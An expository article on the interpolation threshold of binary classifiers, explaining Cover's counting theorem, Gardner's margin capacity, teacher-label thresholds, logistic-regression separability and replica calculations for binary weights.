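# The interpolation threshold in classifiers: when a model can fit every training example

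## Training examples as constraints on the weights

A binary classifier is a function that sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, computes a single number f(x), and outputs +1 (say, "dog") when f(x) is positive and −1 ("cat") when it is negative. The function f depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match the known labels of a collection of examples, the training set.

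Many settings of the weights fit every example in a small training set, but usually none does once the set is large enough. The interpolation threshold, α_c, is the largest number of training examples per weight at which a setting with zero errors still exists. Physicists also call it the critical capacity or storage capacity.

Interest in the threshold grew after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image-recognition networks, trained with their usual settings, fit a training set perfectly even when every label was random. The same networks predict new images well when they train on the true labels, so the capacity to memorise does not by itself prevent a model from predicting well. Researchers want to know how much of this capacity a given network has and what determines it.

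### One inequality per example

The simplest classifier is the perceptron, or linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and divides by √N: f(x) = (w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N)/√N. The division keeps the size of f steady as N grows and doesn't change its sign. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1. The classifier is right exactly when f(x) and y have the same sign, that is, when y·f(x) > 0.

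Suppose a classifier has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example is the input (3, −1) with label −1. The classifier gets this example right if −(3w₁ − w₂) > 0, that is, if w₂ > 3w₁. A second example, (1, 1) with label +1, requires w₁ + w₂ > 0. The weights (0, 1) satisfy both inequalities. If a third example, (0, 1), has label +1, it requires w₂ > 0, and the weights (0, 1) still work. If its label is −1, it requires w₂ < 0. Then w₁ must be positive by the second inequality, so w₂ must also be positive by the first. This contradicts w₂ < 0, so no training method can fit all three examples with these two weights.

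In general, P examples give P inequalities, and a perfect fit is a setting of the weights that satisfies all of them. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) describes this geometrically. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the answers, so one can fix their overall length and treat each setting as a point on a sphere in N dimensions. Each example rules out half of the sphere, and the perfect fits are the points that none of the P examples rules out. Each new example either shrinks this region or leaves it unchanged, and eventually the region is empty.

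Other architectures also give one inequality per example, but the allowed weights can form a different shape. If each weight may only be +1 or −1, the candidates are the 2^N corners of a cube inside the sphere, and the examples rule out corners. With a hidden layer, f is a more complicated function of the weights, and the region that one example allows need not be a half-sphere. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, write one inequality per example for a two-layer network.

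Often each training example must satisfy y·f(x) ≥ κ, which for positive κ is stricter than having the correct sign. The margin κ is the minimum amount by which every example must lie on the correct side, and the length of the weights is fixed so that κ is meaningful. With a positive margin, small changes to a training input don't change its predicted label. Each inequality is also harder to satisfy, so the threshold falls as κ rises. A negative margin lets examples lie on the wrong side by up to |κ|. If no margin is stated, κ is zero.

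The size of the threshold depends on these constraints being inequalities. In linear regression, the model must output an exact number for each example, so each example is an equation. N independent equations determine all N weights, so a perfect fit is generally impossible beyond one example per weight. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the threshold differs in classification because an equation removes a dimension from the set of allowed weights, while an inequality only removes the part of the set outside a half-space. With random labels, a linear classifier's threshold is two examples per weight.

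### Why the change is sharp

The constraint density α = P/N is the ratio of training examples (P) to trainable weights (N). A problem is satisfiable (SAT) if at least one setting of the weights meets all P constraints, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does.

The terms come from logic. The random satisfiability problem is to determine whether any assignment of N true-or-false variables makes all of M randomly drawn clauses true. Clauses correspond to examples and variables to weights, and the control parameter is again a ratio, M/N. With three variables per clause, large random instances change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, review how the two subjects came together.

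A small problem has no sharp threshold, because whether a perfect fit exists depends on chance. In a classifier with a single weight, each randomly labeled example requires the weight to be positive or negative with equal probability, so a perfect fit exists only if all P examples require the same sign. The probability of this is 1 for one example, 1/2 for two, 1/4 for three and 1/8 for four. It falls gradually, and no value of α marks a sharp change from possible to impossible. Adding examples while N stays fixed never makes the drop sharper than this, and adding weights while P stays fixed makes every problem easy to fit. The threshold is therefore studied in the limit where P and N grow together and α = P/N stays fixed.

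The transition becomes sharp as the number of weights N grows because the number of solutions is exponential in N. For weights of ±1, Malatesta writes the typical number of perfect fits as e^(Nφ), where φ, the entropy of solutions, depends on α and decreases as α grows. The logarithm of the count behaves like a sum of many random contributions, so it varies by roughly √N between training sets. Suppose φ = 0.01. With 100 weights, Nφ is 1, so the typical count is about three and an unlucky training set can easily have none. With a million weights, Nφ is 10,000 and varies by only about a thousand, so practically every training set has an enormous number of solutions. If the calculated φ is slightly negative instead, practically no training set has a solution. With continuous weights, one measures the volume of solutions instead of counting them, and the details differ, but the exponential dependence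 on N has the same effect.

Mathematicians have proved that the step exists for some models. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (Xu, 2019) considers weights of ±1 and a random collection of constraints. It shows that the probability of having no solution climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when the density of constraints rises by a factor that tends to 1 as N grows. Sun and Nakajima later covered a wider class of inputs, including Gaussian ones, according to *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025). These results show that the step is narrow at each large N, but not that its position converges to a single value as N increases. *Critical Window of The Symmetric Perceptron* (2022) cites a conjecture by Ding and Sun that for binary weights the uncertain zone is of order √N examples wide. For a million weights, that would be roughly a thousand examples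 out of several hundred thousand.

The fixed ratio is also somewhat realistic. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) places large language models near interpolation because the most compute-efficient training recipes increase parameters and text tokens in equal proportion. The comparison is loose, since a token is one choice among many thousands and constrains the weights differently from a ±1 label, but proportional growth does mean that α need not fall towards 0 as models get larger.

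### Two ways across

Adding data to a fixed model raises P, and therefore α, until the model crosses the threshold and a satisfiable problem becomes unsatisfiable. In simulations, Montanari and colleagues held the number of weights at 800 and varied the number of examples. They found that past a certain number of examples, no linear classifier could separate the two classes.

The other route keeps the data fixed and changes the model. Shrinking the model lowers N, which raises α until a perfect fit is no longer possible. Most experiments on neural networks instead start with a network too small to fit the data and widen it until it fits. The natural axis for these experiments is 1/α, the number of weights per example, or degree of overparameterisation, which puts the unsatisfiable side on the left.

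"Below the threshold" can mean either side, depending on the quantity on the axis, and this often causes confusion. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, use model capacity and write that below the threshold no setting of the parameters achieves zero training error. *Tractability from overparametrization* (2021) uses examples per weight, written δ, so a perfect fit exists below the threshold and not above it. When the axis is α, "below the threshold" always means the satisfiable side.

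| Work | Ratio on the axis | Side where a perfect fit exists |
|---|---|---|
| Malatesta | α = P/N, examples per weight | below |
| *Tractability from overparametrization* | δ = n/d, examples per weight | below |
| Montanari and colleagues | ψ = p/n, weights per example | above |
| Huang and Deng | model capacity | above |

Converting is easy. The random-label threshold of 1/2 that Montanari and colleagues quote for ψ is the same fact as α_c = 2.

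When the data have structure, however, the two routes can meet the threshold at different values of α. Photographs of one rigid object under changing light and viewing angle contain thousands of pixels but only a few independent sources of variation. The number of such sources is the latent dimension D. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) models this by drawing D random numbers for each example, which a fixed random layer turns into the N features that the trainable weights act on. Then α = (P/D) × (D/N). Widening the network changes only the width ratio D/N, while adding data raises only P/D. The threshold α_c in this model is a function of P/D, so it stays fixed as the network widens but changes as the dataset grows.

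### Overparameterised compared with what?

Latent dimension also makes the word "overparameterised" ambiguous. It can mean that a model has more weights than training examples (α < 1) or more weights than the data have latent dimensions (N > D), and neither condition implies the other.

Baldassi and colleagues generated data sets of 10,005 examples from 2,001 latent variables and trained two-layer networks of different sizes on them. At about 3,600 weights, their two training methods began to find perfect fits for at least half of the data sets. A network of that size has 1.8 weights per latent dimension but only 0.36 per example, so it is overparameterised relative to the latent dimension but not relative to the number of examples.

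Montanari and colleagues use "overparameterised" in yet another sense, for any model on the satisfiable side of the threshold. A linear classifier with 600 weights and 1,000 randomly labelled examples is overparameterised in this sense, because its threshold is about 1,200 examples, twice the number of weights. The meaning of a claim about overparameterised networks therefore depends on which comparison is intended.

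### Random labels and teacher labels

The threshold depends on how the labels are generated. With random labels, a coin toss decides each y independently of x. No rule can predict the labels of new inputs, so the only question is how many examples the model can store. Physicists call this the storage problem, and Malatesta describes it as the extreme case of noisy data. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, as Gaussian ones are, then flipping the sign of every input with label −1 gives an equally likely set of inputs, all with label +1. The half-spheres therefore point in independent random directions, and as examples are added, they eventually have no point in common.

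Teacher labels come from a fixed rule (the teacher) that the trained model (the student) tries to reproduce. If both are linear classifiers of the same kind, every half-sphere contains the teacher's weights, so the half-spheres are no longer independent and the problem is satisfiable at every α. More data only reduces the number of solutions. For binary weights, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), there are exponentially many solutions up to about 1.245 examples per weight, and only the teacher beyond that.

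A threshold reappears when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. In the model of Baldassi and colleagues, the teacher labels each example from its D latent variables, while the student works with N distorted features and may have no weights that match the teacher on every input. Noise has a similar effect. In the model of Montanari and colleagues, a linear rule sets only the probability of each label, so some labels go against the rule, and with enough such labels no linear classifier can fit every example. In both cases the student can capture part of the pattern, and the constraints conflict less than they would if the labels were random.

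### A property of the problem

The definition of α_c does not involve the method used to find the weights. Baldassi and colleagues state as a principle that the threshold depends on the properties of the training data and on the architecture, but not on the learning algorithm. The architecture here includes which values the weights may take, and the data includes the rule that assigns the labels.

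This is close to true by definition when the threshold is defined by whether a fit exists, but whether it applies to training is a separate question. Training results give evidence in only one direction. A run that ends with zero errors proves that some set of weights fits every example, while a run that ends with errors proves very little, because another method might have found a fit. Annesi and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard method of training networks in small steps that reduce the loss, stops short of capacity in a classifier with a negative margin. The density at which training begins to fail is therefore a lower estimate of α_c, and possibly a poor one.

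For a linear classifier with continuous weights, linear programming can efficiently determine whether the P inequalities have a common solution. No known efficient method always gives the answer for binary weights or trained hidden layers, so the threshold for large networks of those kinds has to be calculated theoretically.

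## The linear classifier: why the threshold is two examples per weight

The linear classifier is the one case where an elementary count gives the threshold. P points have 2^P possible labellings, and in 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of how many of them a linear classifier can produce. If it can produce L of them, coin-toss labels are separable (some weights fit every label) with probability L/2^P. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces the count back to the Swiss geometer Ludwig Schläfli, and the probability to a 1962 paper by Wendel.

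### Counting the labellings

Each example x divides the space of weights in two along the hyperplane where f(x) = 0. This is a line through the origin if there are two weights and a plane through the origin if there are three. The classifier outputs +1 for x on one side and −1 on the other. Together, P examples divide the space into regions, and two settings of the weights give the same labelling exactly when they lie in the same region. The number of possible labellings is therefore the number of regions.

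With two weights, P lines through the origin make 2P sectors. The earlier examples (3, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 1) give three lines and therefore six sectors, but three examples have eight labellings, so two are impossible. These are (−1, +1, −1), which led to a contradiction before, and the same labelling with every sign flipped, (+1, −1, +1).

For more weights, add the examples one at a time. Let L(P, N) be the number of regions that P hyperplanes make in N dimensions. A new hyperplane splits each region it passes through and leaves the others whole, so it adds one region for each one it crosses. To count those, look at the new hyperplane itself. The P old hyperplanes cut it into pieces, one piece for each region it crosses, and it has N − 1 dimensions, so there are L(P, N−1) pieces. Hence

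L(P+1, N) = L(P, N) + L(P, N−1).

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) solves this recursion by counting paths. Going from P examples back to one takes P − 1 steps, and each step either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Then C(P−1, k) paths lower the dimension exactly k times. A path ends with one hyperplane in N − k dimensions, which makes two regions as long as N − k is at least 1. Adding up the paths gives Cover's result:

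L(P, N) = 2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)].

With four examples and three weights, a linear classifier can fit 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. When the number of examples P is at most the number of weights N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so the count is 2^P and the classifier can fit any labelling.

The formula does not depend on where the points are, as long as they are in general position, which *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines as every subset of at most N points being linearly independent. Points drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution satisfy this with probability 1. If the points all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the same formula holds with the dimension of the subspace in place of N.

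Real data are often close to this second case. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend the count to data made of several low-dimensional pieces and prove that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one piece spans. A set of thousand-pixel images that lies in a flat 50-dimensional subspace therefore has a threshold of about 100 examples, not 2,000. A curved piece can span many more dimensions than it has itself, which raises the count. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) measure a related capacity in trained image networks, where each point is replaced by the whole cloud of inputs from one class.

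### Why the answer is two

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that random labels are separable:

2^(1−P) · [C(P−1, 0) + … + C(P−1, N−1)].

This is also the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. With P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of the two counts, heads or tails, is at most N − 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the probability is exactly 1/2 for every N.

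| Examples per weight | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.93 | above 0.999 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 3.0 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With ten weights, the change from separable to inseparable is gradual. Fifteen examples are usually separable, and thirty are still separable about 3 times in 100. With a hundred weights, most of the change happens between 180 and 220 examples.

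The coin tosses also give the width of the transition. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate the binomial sum with a Gaussian curve. The probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 2.6·√(2N) examples. That is about 36 examples at N = 100 and about 360 at N = 10,000, where the threshold is 20,000. The transition gets wider as N grows, but its width relative to the threshold shrinks like 1/√N.

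The factor of two also appears if you add randomly labelled examples until no choice of the N weights fits them all. The largest number of examples that can be fitted has the same distribution as the number of tosses a fair coin needs to give N heads. Each head takes two tosses on average, so the mean is exactly 2N. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives this mean from Cover's formula.

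Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001, as Kuchelmeister recounts, that Cover's probability is the smallest possible when the examples are independent and the inputs multiplied by their labels have a continuous distribution. For this wide class of data, a relation between inputs and labels can therefore raise the threshold of a linear classifier with unrestricted weights, but cannot lower it below two examples per weight.

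### The cost of a margin

Cover's count only uses signs, so it gives no threshold for a margin κ above zero. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner found one in the late 1980s by a method that *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) reviews. She calculated what fraction of the sphere of weights meets every constraint, and averaged its logarithm over random training sets. For the average she used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered systems. The calculation follows the overlap q, the cosine of the angle between two typical solutions. With few examples, two solutions point in unrelated directions and q is near 0. As examples accumulate, the region of solutions shrinks and q rises, reaching 1 at the threshold. Setting q = 1 gives

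1/α_c(κ) = ∫ (t + κ)² · e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt, with t running from −κ to ∞.

At κ = 0 the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or 1/2, so α_c = 2. The margin κ is measured in standard deviations of f(x) for a random input, where the weight vector has length √N and each input number has variance 1. A margin of 0.5 cuts the threshold by more than half, to 0.96 examples per weight. The threshold falls to 0.52 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 2.

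Mathematicians have since proved the formula for margins κ ≥ 0, and *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023) says convexity helped a great deal. If two weight settings meet every constraint, so does their average. The average is shorter, but stretching it back to the required length cannot reduce a non-negative margin, so the solutions form a single connected region. With a negative margin, stretching can push an example below the allowed margin, and the argument fails.

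### Equations and inequalities compared

Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, gives a short proof of the formula that also shows why regression and classification have different thresholds. He uses Gordon's comparison inequality, a theorem about Gaussian random variables, to replace the P × N table of random inputs with two lists of random numbers, one with a number for each example and the other with a number for each weight.

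To interpret the result, suppose each example gets a random score t from a standard Gaussian, as if the weights had not been adjusted to fit it. Its shortfall is κ − t if t is below κ, and zero otherwise. For large N, a perfect fit exists when the P squared shortfalls add up to less than N, which is the total squared correction that N weights can supply.

At κ = 0, half the examples already have the right sign and need no correction. The others have an average squared shortfall of 1, so the average over all examples is 1/2. The total is P/2, which is less than N when P < 2N.

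If we replace each inequality with an equation that requires the score to be exactly zero, a score that is too high needs correcting as much as one that is too low. The average squared correction is then 1 per example, so the limit is P = N. Regression targets other than zero give the same limit if the weights can be any length, because long weights make the targets negligible compared with the scores.

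At the classification threshold, the examples that needed correcting end up exactly on the decision boundary. There are about N of them, which is the number of equations needed to determine N weights. The other N examples are on the correct side without correction.

### Labels that are partly predictable

Random labels are the hardest case, and real labels depend on the inputs. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculated the threshold for logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. In this model the probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an optional constant called the intercept. Statisticians usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the data are separable,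 no choice is best, because scaling up a separating set of weights always increases the probability. Candès and Sur therefore looked for the point at which the data stop being separable, which is the same threshold.

They proved that the change is sharp for Gaussian inputs. With n examples, it happens within a range of p/n (weights per example) whose width is of order 1/√n. If s has no variance and no intercept, each label is equally likely to be either class, and the threshold is Cover's two examples per weight. As s varies more between inputs, the labels become more predictable and the threshold rises without limit.

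An intercept changes the threshold when one label is more common than the other. Suppose 90% of the labels are +1 and the inputs carry no information about them. Candès and Sur calculate a threshold of 0.255 weights per example for a classifier with an intercept, or about 3.9 examples per weight. In simulations with 4,000 examples, no data set was separable below 0.24 weights per example, and all were separable above 0.28. Kuchelmeister shows that without an intercept, the imbalance has no effect as long as the inputs are symmetric around zero, so the threshold stays at two examples per weight.

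Montanari and colleagues give a general formula for a classifier without an intercept, when the probability of each label depends on one linear combination of Gaussian inputs. Let G be that combination, scaled to variance 1, let Y be the label, and let Z be an independent standard Gaussian. Write (u)₋ for the size of u when u is negative, and zero otherwise. Then

1/α_c = min over c ≥ 0 of E[(cYG + Z)₋²],

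where E denotes the average.

This extends the calculation with shortfalls. The score now has two terms: cYG comes from the part of the weights along the teacher's direction, and Z comes from the rest. A larger c helps the examples whose labels agree with the teacher's linear rule and hurts the others, and the minimum over c gives the best compromise. If the labels are random, c = 0 is best and the average is 1/2.

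### A teacher that the features only partly explain

The formula has a simple closed form in a case that comes up often in the theory of neural networks. A teacher computes a signal s with variance 1 and labels each example by the sign of s. The classifier has access only to features, and a linear function of them can recover a share R² of the variance of s, the explained share. The rest might come from inputs that the classifier does not receive, or from distortion by a fixed hidden layer. Montanari and colleagues study the first case and show that the missing inputs act as noise in the labels. If everything is Gaussian, one can write

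s = R·G + √(1 − R²)·G′,

where G is the recoverable part and G′ is an independent Gaussian that the classifier cannot use.

The reduction below is a calculation from the published formula.

1. Reversing the signs of G, G′ and the label together changes nothing, so it is enough to consider examples with s > 0, for which Y = 1.
2. The score cG + Z has variance 1 + c². Let φ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the score and s, so that cos φ = cR/√(1 + c²). (Here φ is an angle, not the entropy of solutions.)
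3. Two Gaussian variables with correlation cos φ can be drawn as projections of one random point in the plane. Integrating over the directions where the score is negative and s is positive gives E[(cYG + Z)₋²] = (1 + c²)·(φ − sin φ · cos φ)/π.
4. The definition of φ gives 1 + c² = R²/(R² − cos²φ) for R² above 0. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives φ·cot φ = R². At that angle the whole expression simplifies to φ/π.

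The threshold is therefore

α_c = π/φ, where φ·cot φ = R².

If R² = 0, then φ = π/2 and the threshold is two examples per weight. If R² = 1, the labels are an exact linear function of the features, and the data are separable however many examples there are. The table also gives the share of labels that differ from the prediction of the best linear rule, the sign of G.

| Explained share R² | Labels that contradict the best linear rule | Threshold α_c |
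|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.70 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 3.72 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.79 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 18.2 |
| 1 | 0% | none |

The threshold rises slowly at first. Features that recover half of the teacher's signal raise it only 35% above the capacity for random labels. Close to R² = 1 the threshold is about 1.81/√(1 − R²), so cutting the unexplained share, 1 − R², to a quarter doubles it. The angle φ also determines the accuracy at the threshold, where the fitted classifier disagrees with the teacher on a fraction φ/π = 1/α_c of new inputs.

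The threshold depends on where the contradicting labels fall as well as how many there are. If the features explain the teacher completely but 10% of the labels, chosen at random, have been flipped, the same formula, applied to a very steep label rule, gives a threshold of about 3.0. With R² = 0.9, about the same share of labels contradicts the best linear rule, but the threshold is 5.8. Most of these labels belong to inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small correction puts them on the right side. Random flips also affect inputs far from the boundary, which need large corrections.

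### Why the covariance of the inputs drops out

Real features are correlated and vary in scale, but the formula doesn't include their covariance matrix, the table of their variances and covariances. Candès and Sur explain this with a change of coordinates. Any Gaussian input with covariance Σ is a matrix times an input with independent components of variance 1. If the matrix is invertible, it can be moved from the inputs to the weights, so each setting of the weights in one coordinate system corresponds to a setting in the other that gives exactly the same outputs. A perfect fit therefore exists in both systems or in neither.

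Independent Gaussian components of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate the coordinates until the first component is G. The other N − 1 components are independent of the labels, so only the relation between G and the label matters, and for a sign teacher R² determines it completely. The covariance still affects the threshold through R² = bᵀΣ⁻¹b, where b lists the covariances between the features and the teacher's signal. Two sets of features with very different correlations have the same threshold whenever R² is the same. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, make the same point for logistic labels, where only the number of weights per example and the overall signal strength matter.

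If Σ is not invertible, some features are combinations of others, and only the independent ones count towards N. With a positive margin, the covariance matters again, because changing coordinates changes the length of the weights. The argument needs Gaussian inputs, since rotation generally changes other distributions. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove a similar formula for some other distributions and other ways of generating labels, but warn that it may fail for heavy-tailed inputs such as log-normal ones.

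### Finite samples

The formulas above describe the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow together. Real data sets are finite, and their labels may be much more predictable than the limit allows for. In *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026) prove bounds for finite data with Gaussian inputs and logistic labels. Let B be the signal strength (the length of the teacher's weight vector), or e ≈ 2.72 if that is larger. The data stop being separable when the number of examples is of order B·N. Well above B·N, the probability that P examples are separable is exponentially small in P/B. Well below B·N, the probability that they are not separable is exponentially small in at least √N.

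The closed form also gives a threshold proportional to the signal strength when the signal is strong. Suppose s is a·G plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with the sum rescaled to variance 1, so that a is the signal strength. Then 1 − R² = 1/(1 + a²), and for a strong signal the threshold is about 1.81·a examples per weight. The finite-sample bounds do not give the constant of proportionality, but they hold for any combination of sample size and signal strength once there are at least 70 weights.

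Chardon and colleagues also describe the perfect fit when the signal is strong and the number of examples is far above both B and N but far below B·N. The teacher's own weights typically do not fit the training set, because some labels differ from the teacher's predictions. Another set of weights does fit it, by using the remaining dimensions to match those labels. This requires both a strong signal and a large number of weights.

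Kuchelmeister derives an exact formula for the probability of separability at any sample size when the inputs are Gaussian. The formula averages over the number of labels that agree with the teacher, which determines the shape of a cone on which the probability depends. The paper also gives a simpler upper bound. Let ε ≤ 1/2 be the share of labels that disagree with the teacher. If 2(N − 1)/P + 5·√(2t/P) is at most ε, the probability that the data are separable is at most 3e^(−t). With 1,001 weights, 100,000 examples and 10% of the labels wrong, this probability is below 1 in 100,000.

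The bound is loose. With 10% wrong labels, it rules out a perfect fit only above 20 examples per weight, but the limiting threshold for random flips is about 3. An older result of Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, which Kuchelmeister quotes, needs 30 examples per weight in the same case but does not require Gaussian inputs.

The type of input matters more when the signal is strong. Chardon and colleagues show that if each input component is +1 or −1, the threshold depends on the direction of the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher uses a single component and gives it weight B. Its score is always +B or −B, so no input lies near the decision boundary. A label then disagrees with the teacher with probability 1/(1 + e^B), whereas with Gaussian inputs that probability falls only like 1/B. As a result, the number of examples needed to make a perfect fit impossible can grow exponentially with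 the signal strength, while for Gaussian inputs it grows proportionally.

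## Binary weights: finding the threshold by counting solutions

The perfect fits of a linear classifier with real-valued weights form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two perfect fits is also a perfect fit. If each weight must be +1 or −1, the perfect fits are instead separate corners of a cube, because the average of two of them has a zero wherever they differ, and a weight cannot be zero. Proofs that rely on convexity therefore no longer work.

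Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, studied binary weights partly because practical devices cannot store weights with unlimited precision, and one bit per weight is the coarsest storage possible. Binary weights also make it easy to compare the number of bits in the weights with the number of random labels they store. Krauth and Mézard predicted a threshold for random labels of about 0.833 examples per weight, less than half the value for real-valued weights.

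### An upper bound from the average count

A setting of the weights chosen before seeing any data predicts each coin-toss label correctly with probability 1/2, so it fits all P examples with probability 2^(−P). The N binary weights have 2^N possible settings, so the number that fit every example, averaged over all possible training sets, is 2^(N−P).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a training set has at least one perfect fit is at most this average. With 1,000 weights and 1,010 examples, that probability is at most 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000. For large N, the threshold therefore cannot exceed one example per weight. Krauth and Mézard point out that information theory gives the same limit, since N one-bit weights cannot store more than N random bits.

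The argument requires only that f have N binary weights, so the limit holds for any such architecture. Imposing a margin lowers the limit. With κ = 1, a linear classifier satisfies a random example's constraint with probability 0.16, and the same counting argument gives a limit of 0.38 examples per weight.

In *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) study a classifier whose output alternates between +1 and −1 in bands as the weighted sum increases. As these bands narrow, the classifier's threshold approaches one example per weight, compared with 0.833 for the ordinary linear classifier.

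### Why the average is misleading

At 0.833 examples per weight, a classifier with 1,000 weights has 2^167, or about 10^50, perfect fits on average. A typical training set has almost none, and the average is so high because a few training sets have enormous numbers of perfect fits.

If each input is multiplied by its label, a setting w fits an example when w has a positive product with the resulting vector. In a random training set, these P vectors point in unrelated directions, and the squared length of their sum is close to PN. If a particular setting w fits every example, each vector points slightly towards w, and these small components add up. For Gaussian inputs, the squared length of the sum rises to about PN·(1 + 0.64α). At α = 0.8 that is 51% more than usual, while chance alone changes it by only about 0.4% when N is 100,000.

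Each training set contributes to the average count in proportion to its number of solutions, so these unusually aligned sets dominate the average. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) use the length of this sum to show that training sets built around a chosen solution differ detectably from ordinary ones at every positive density.

Rare large values affect the logarithm of the count much less than the count itself. Suppose that ln Z, where Z is the number of perfect fits, follows a Gaussian curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The typical count is then e^10, about 22,000, but rare large values raise the average count to e^(10 + 25/2), about 6 billion. In the classifier, ln Z varies by an amount proportional to √N, so its variance is proportional to N, as is the gap between the exponents of the average and typical counts.

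The symmetric binary perceptron avoids this problem by requiring each example's weighted sum to lie between −κ and κ. If w is a solution, then so is −w, so no training set favours one direction. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) gives the exact threshold, which is the number of examples per weight at which the average number of solutions falls to one. With κ = 1, a random example meets the constraint with probability 0.68, and the threshold is 1.82. The limit of one example per weight does not apply here because every example has the same label.

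### The replica calculation

Analyzing the ordinary classifier requires the average of ln Z, which is much harder to calculate than the logarithm of the average of Z. Physicists call the first a quenched average and the second an annealed average. Malatesta explains that the annealed value is an upper bound on the quenched one because the logarithm is a concave function.

The replica method starts from the identity

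ln Z = lim (Z^n − 1)/n as n → 0.

For example, if Z = 100, then ln Z = 4.605, and the right-hand side is 4.713 at n = 0.01 and 4.616 at n = 0.001. The identity replaces the average of a logarithm with the average of a power. Powers are easier to average because, for a whole number n, Z^n counts the ways to choose n settings, called replicas, that all fit the same training set.

Take n = 2. The average of Z² is a sum over pairs of settings, and each pair contributes the probability that both fit all P examples. The examples are independent, so this is the probability that both fit one example, raised to the power P. That probability depends only on the overlap q of the two settings, which for binary weights is the share on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. For Gaussian inputs it is

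1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π).

It equals 1/4 for unrelated settings, 1/3 for an overlap of 0.5, and 1/2 for identical settings.

Most pairs of settings have an overlap q near zero, but pairs with a larger overlap are more likely to fit the same examples. Both effects are exponential in N, so one value of q dominates the sum. This value is about 2α/π when α is small. It is above zero for every positive α, so the average of Z² is exponentially larger than the square of the average of Z.

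With n replicas, the same steps give an expression that depends on the overlap of every pair. Averaging over the training set makes the weights independent of one another but links the replicas, and for large N only the overlaps with the largest contribution matter. The calculation then requires values of n close to zero, although the expression was derived for whole numbers. Extending it to those values requires a guess about how the overlap depends on the pair.

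The simplest guess is replica symmetry, which means that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. The expression then makes sense for any n, and one can let n go to zero. This extension from whole numbers lacks a general mathematical justification.

### The entropy formula

The result is the entropy of solutions φ, the typical value of (ln Z)/N:

φ = E[ln(2·cosh(√r·z))] − r(1 − q)/2 + α·E[ln H((κ + √q·z)/√(1 − q))].

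Here E is an average over a standard Gaussian variable z, and H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. The numbers q and r solve two equations:

q = E[tanh²(√r·z)],

r = α/(1 − q) · E[(g(u)/H(u))²], with u = (κ + √q·z)/√(1 − q),

where g is the Gaussian density. A computer can find them by starting from a guess and applying the two equations repeatedly.

For a given training set, some weights are +1 in nearly all solutions, while others are +1 in about half of them. The average of one weight over the solutions is tanh(√r·z), where z varies from weight to weight. The mean square of these averages is q, the overlap of two solutions drawn at random.

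The last term of φ gives the effect of an additional example on the count. Different solutions give the new example different scores, which follow a Gaussian with mean −√q·z and variance 1 − q, where z now varies from example to example. H is therefore the fraction of solutions that fit the new example, so each example changes ln Z by E[ln H] on average.

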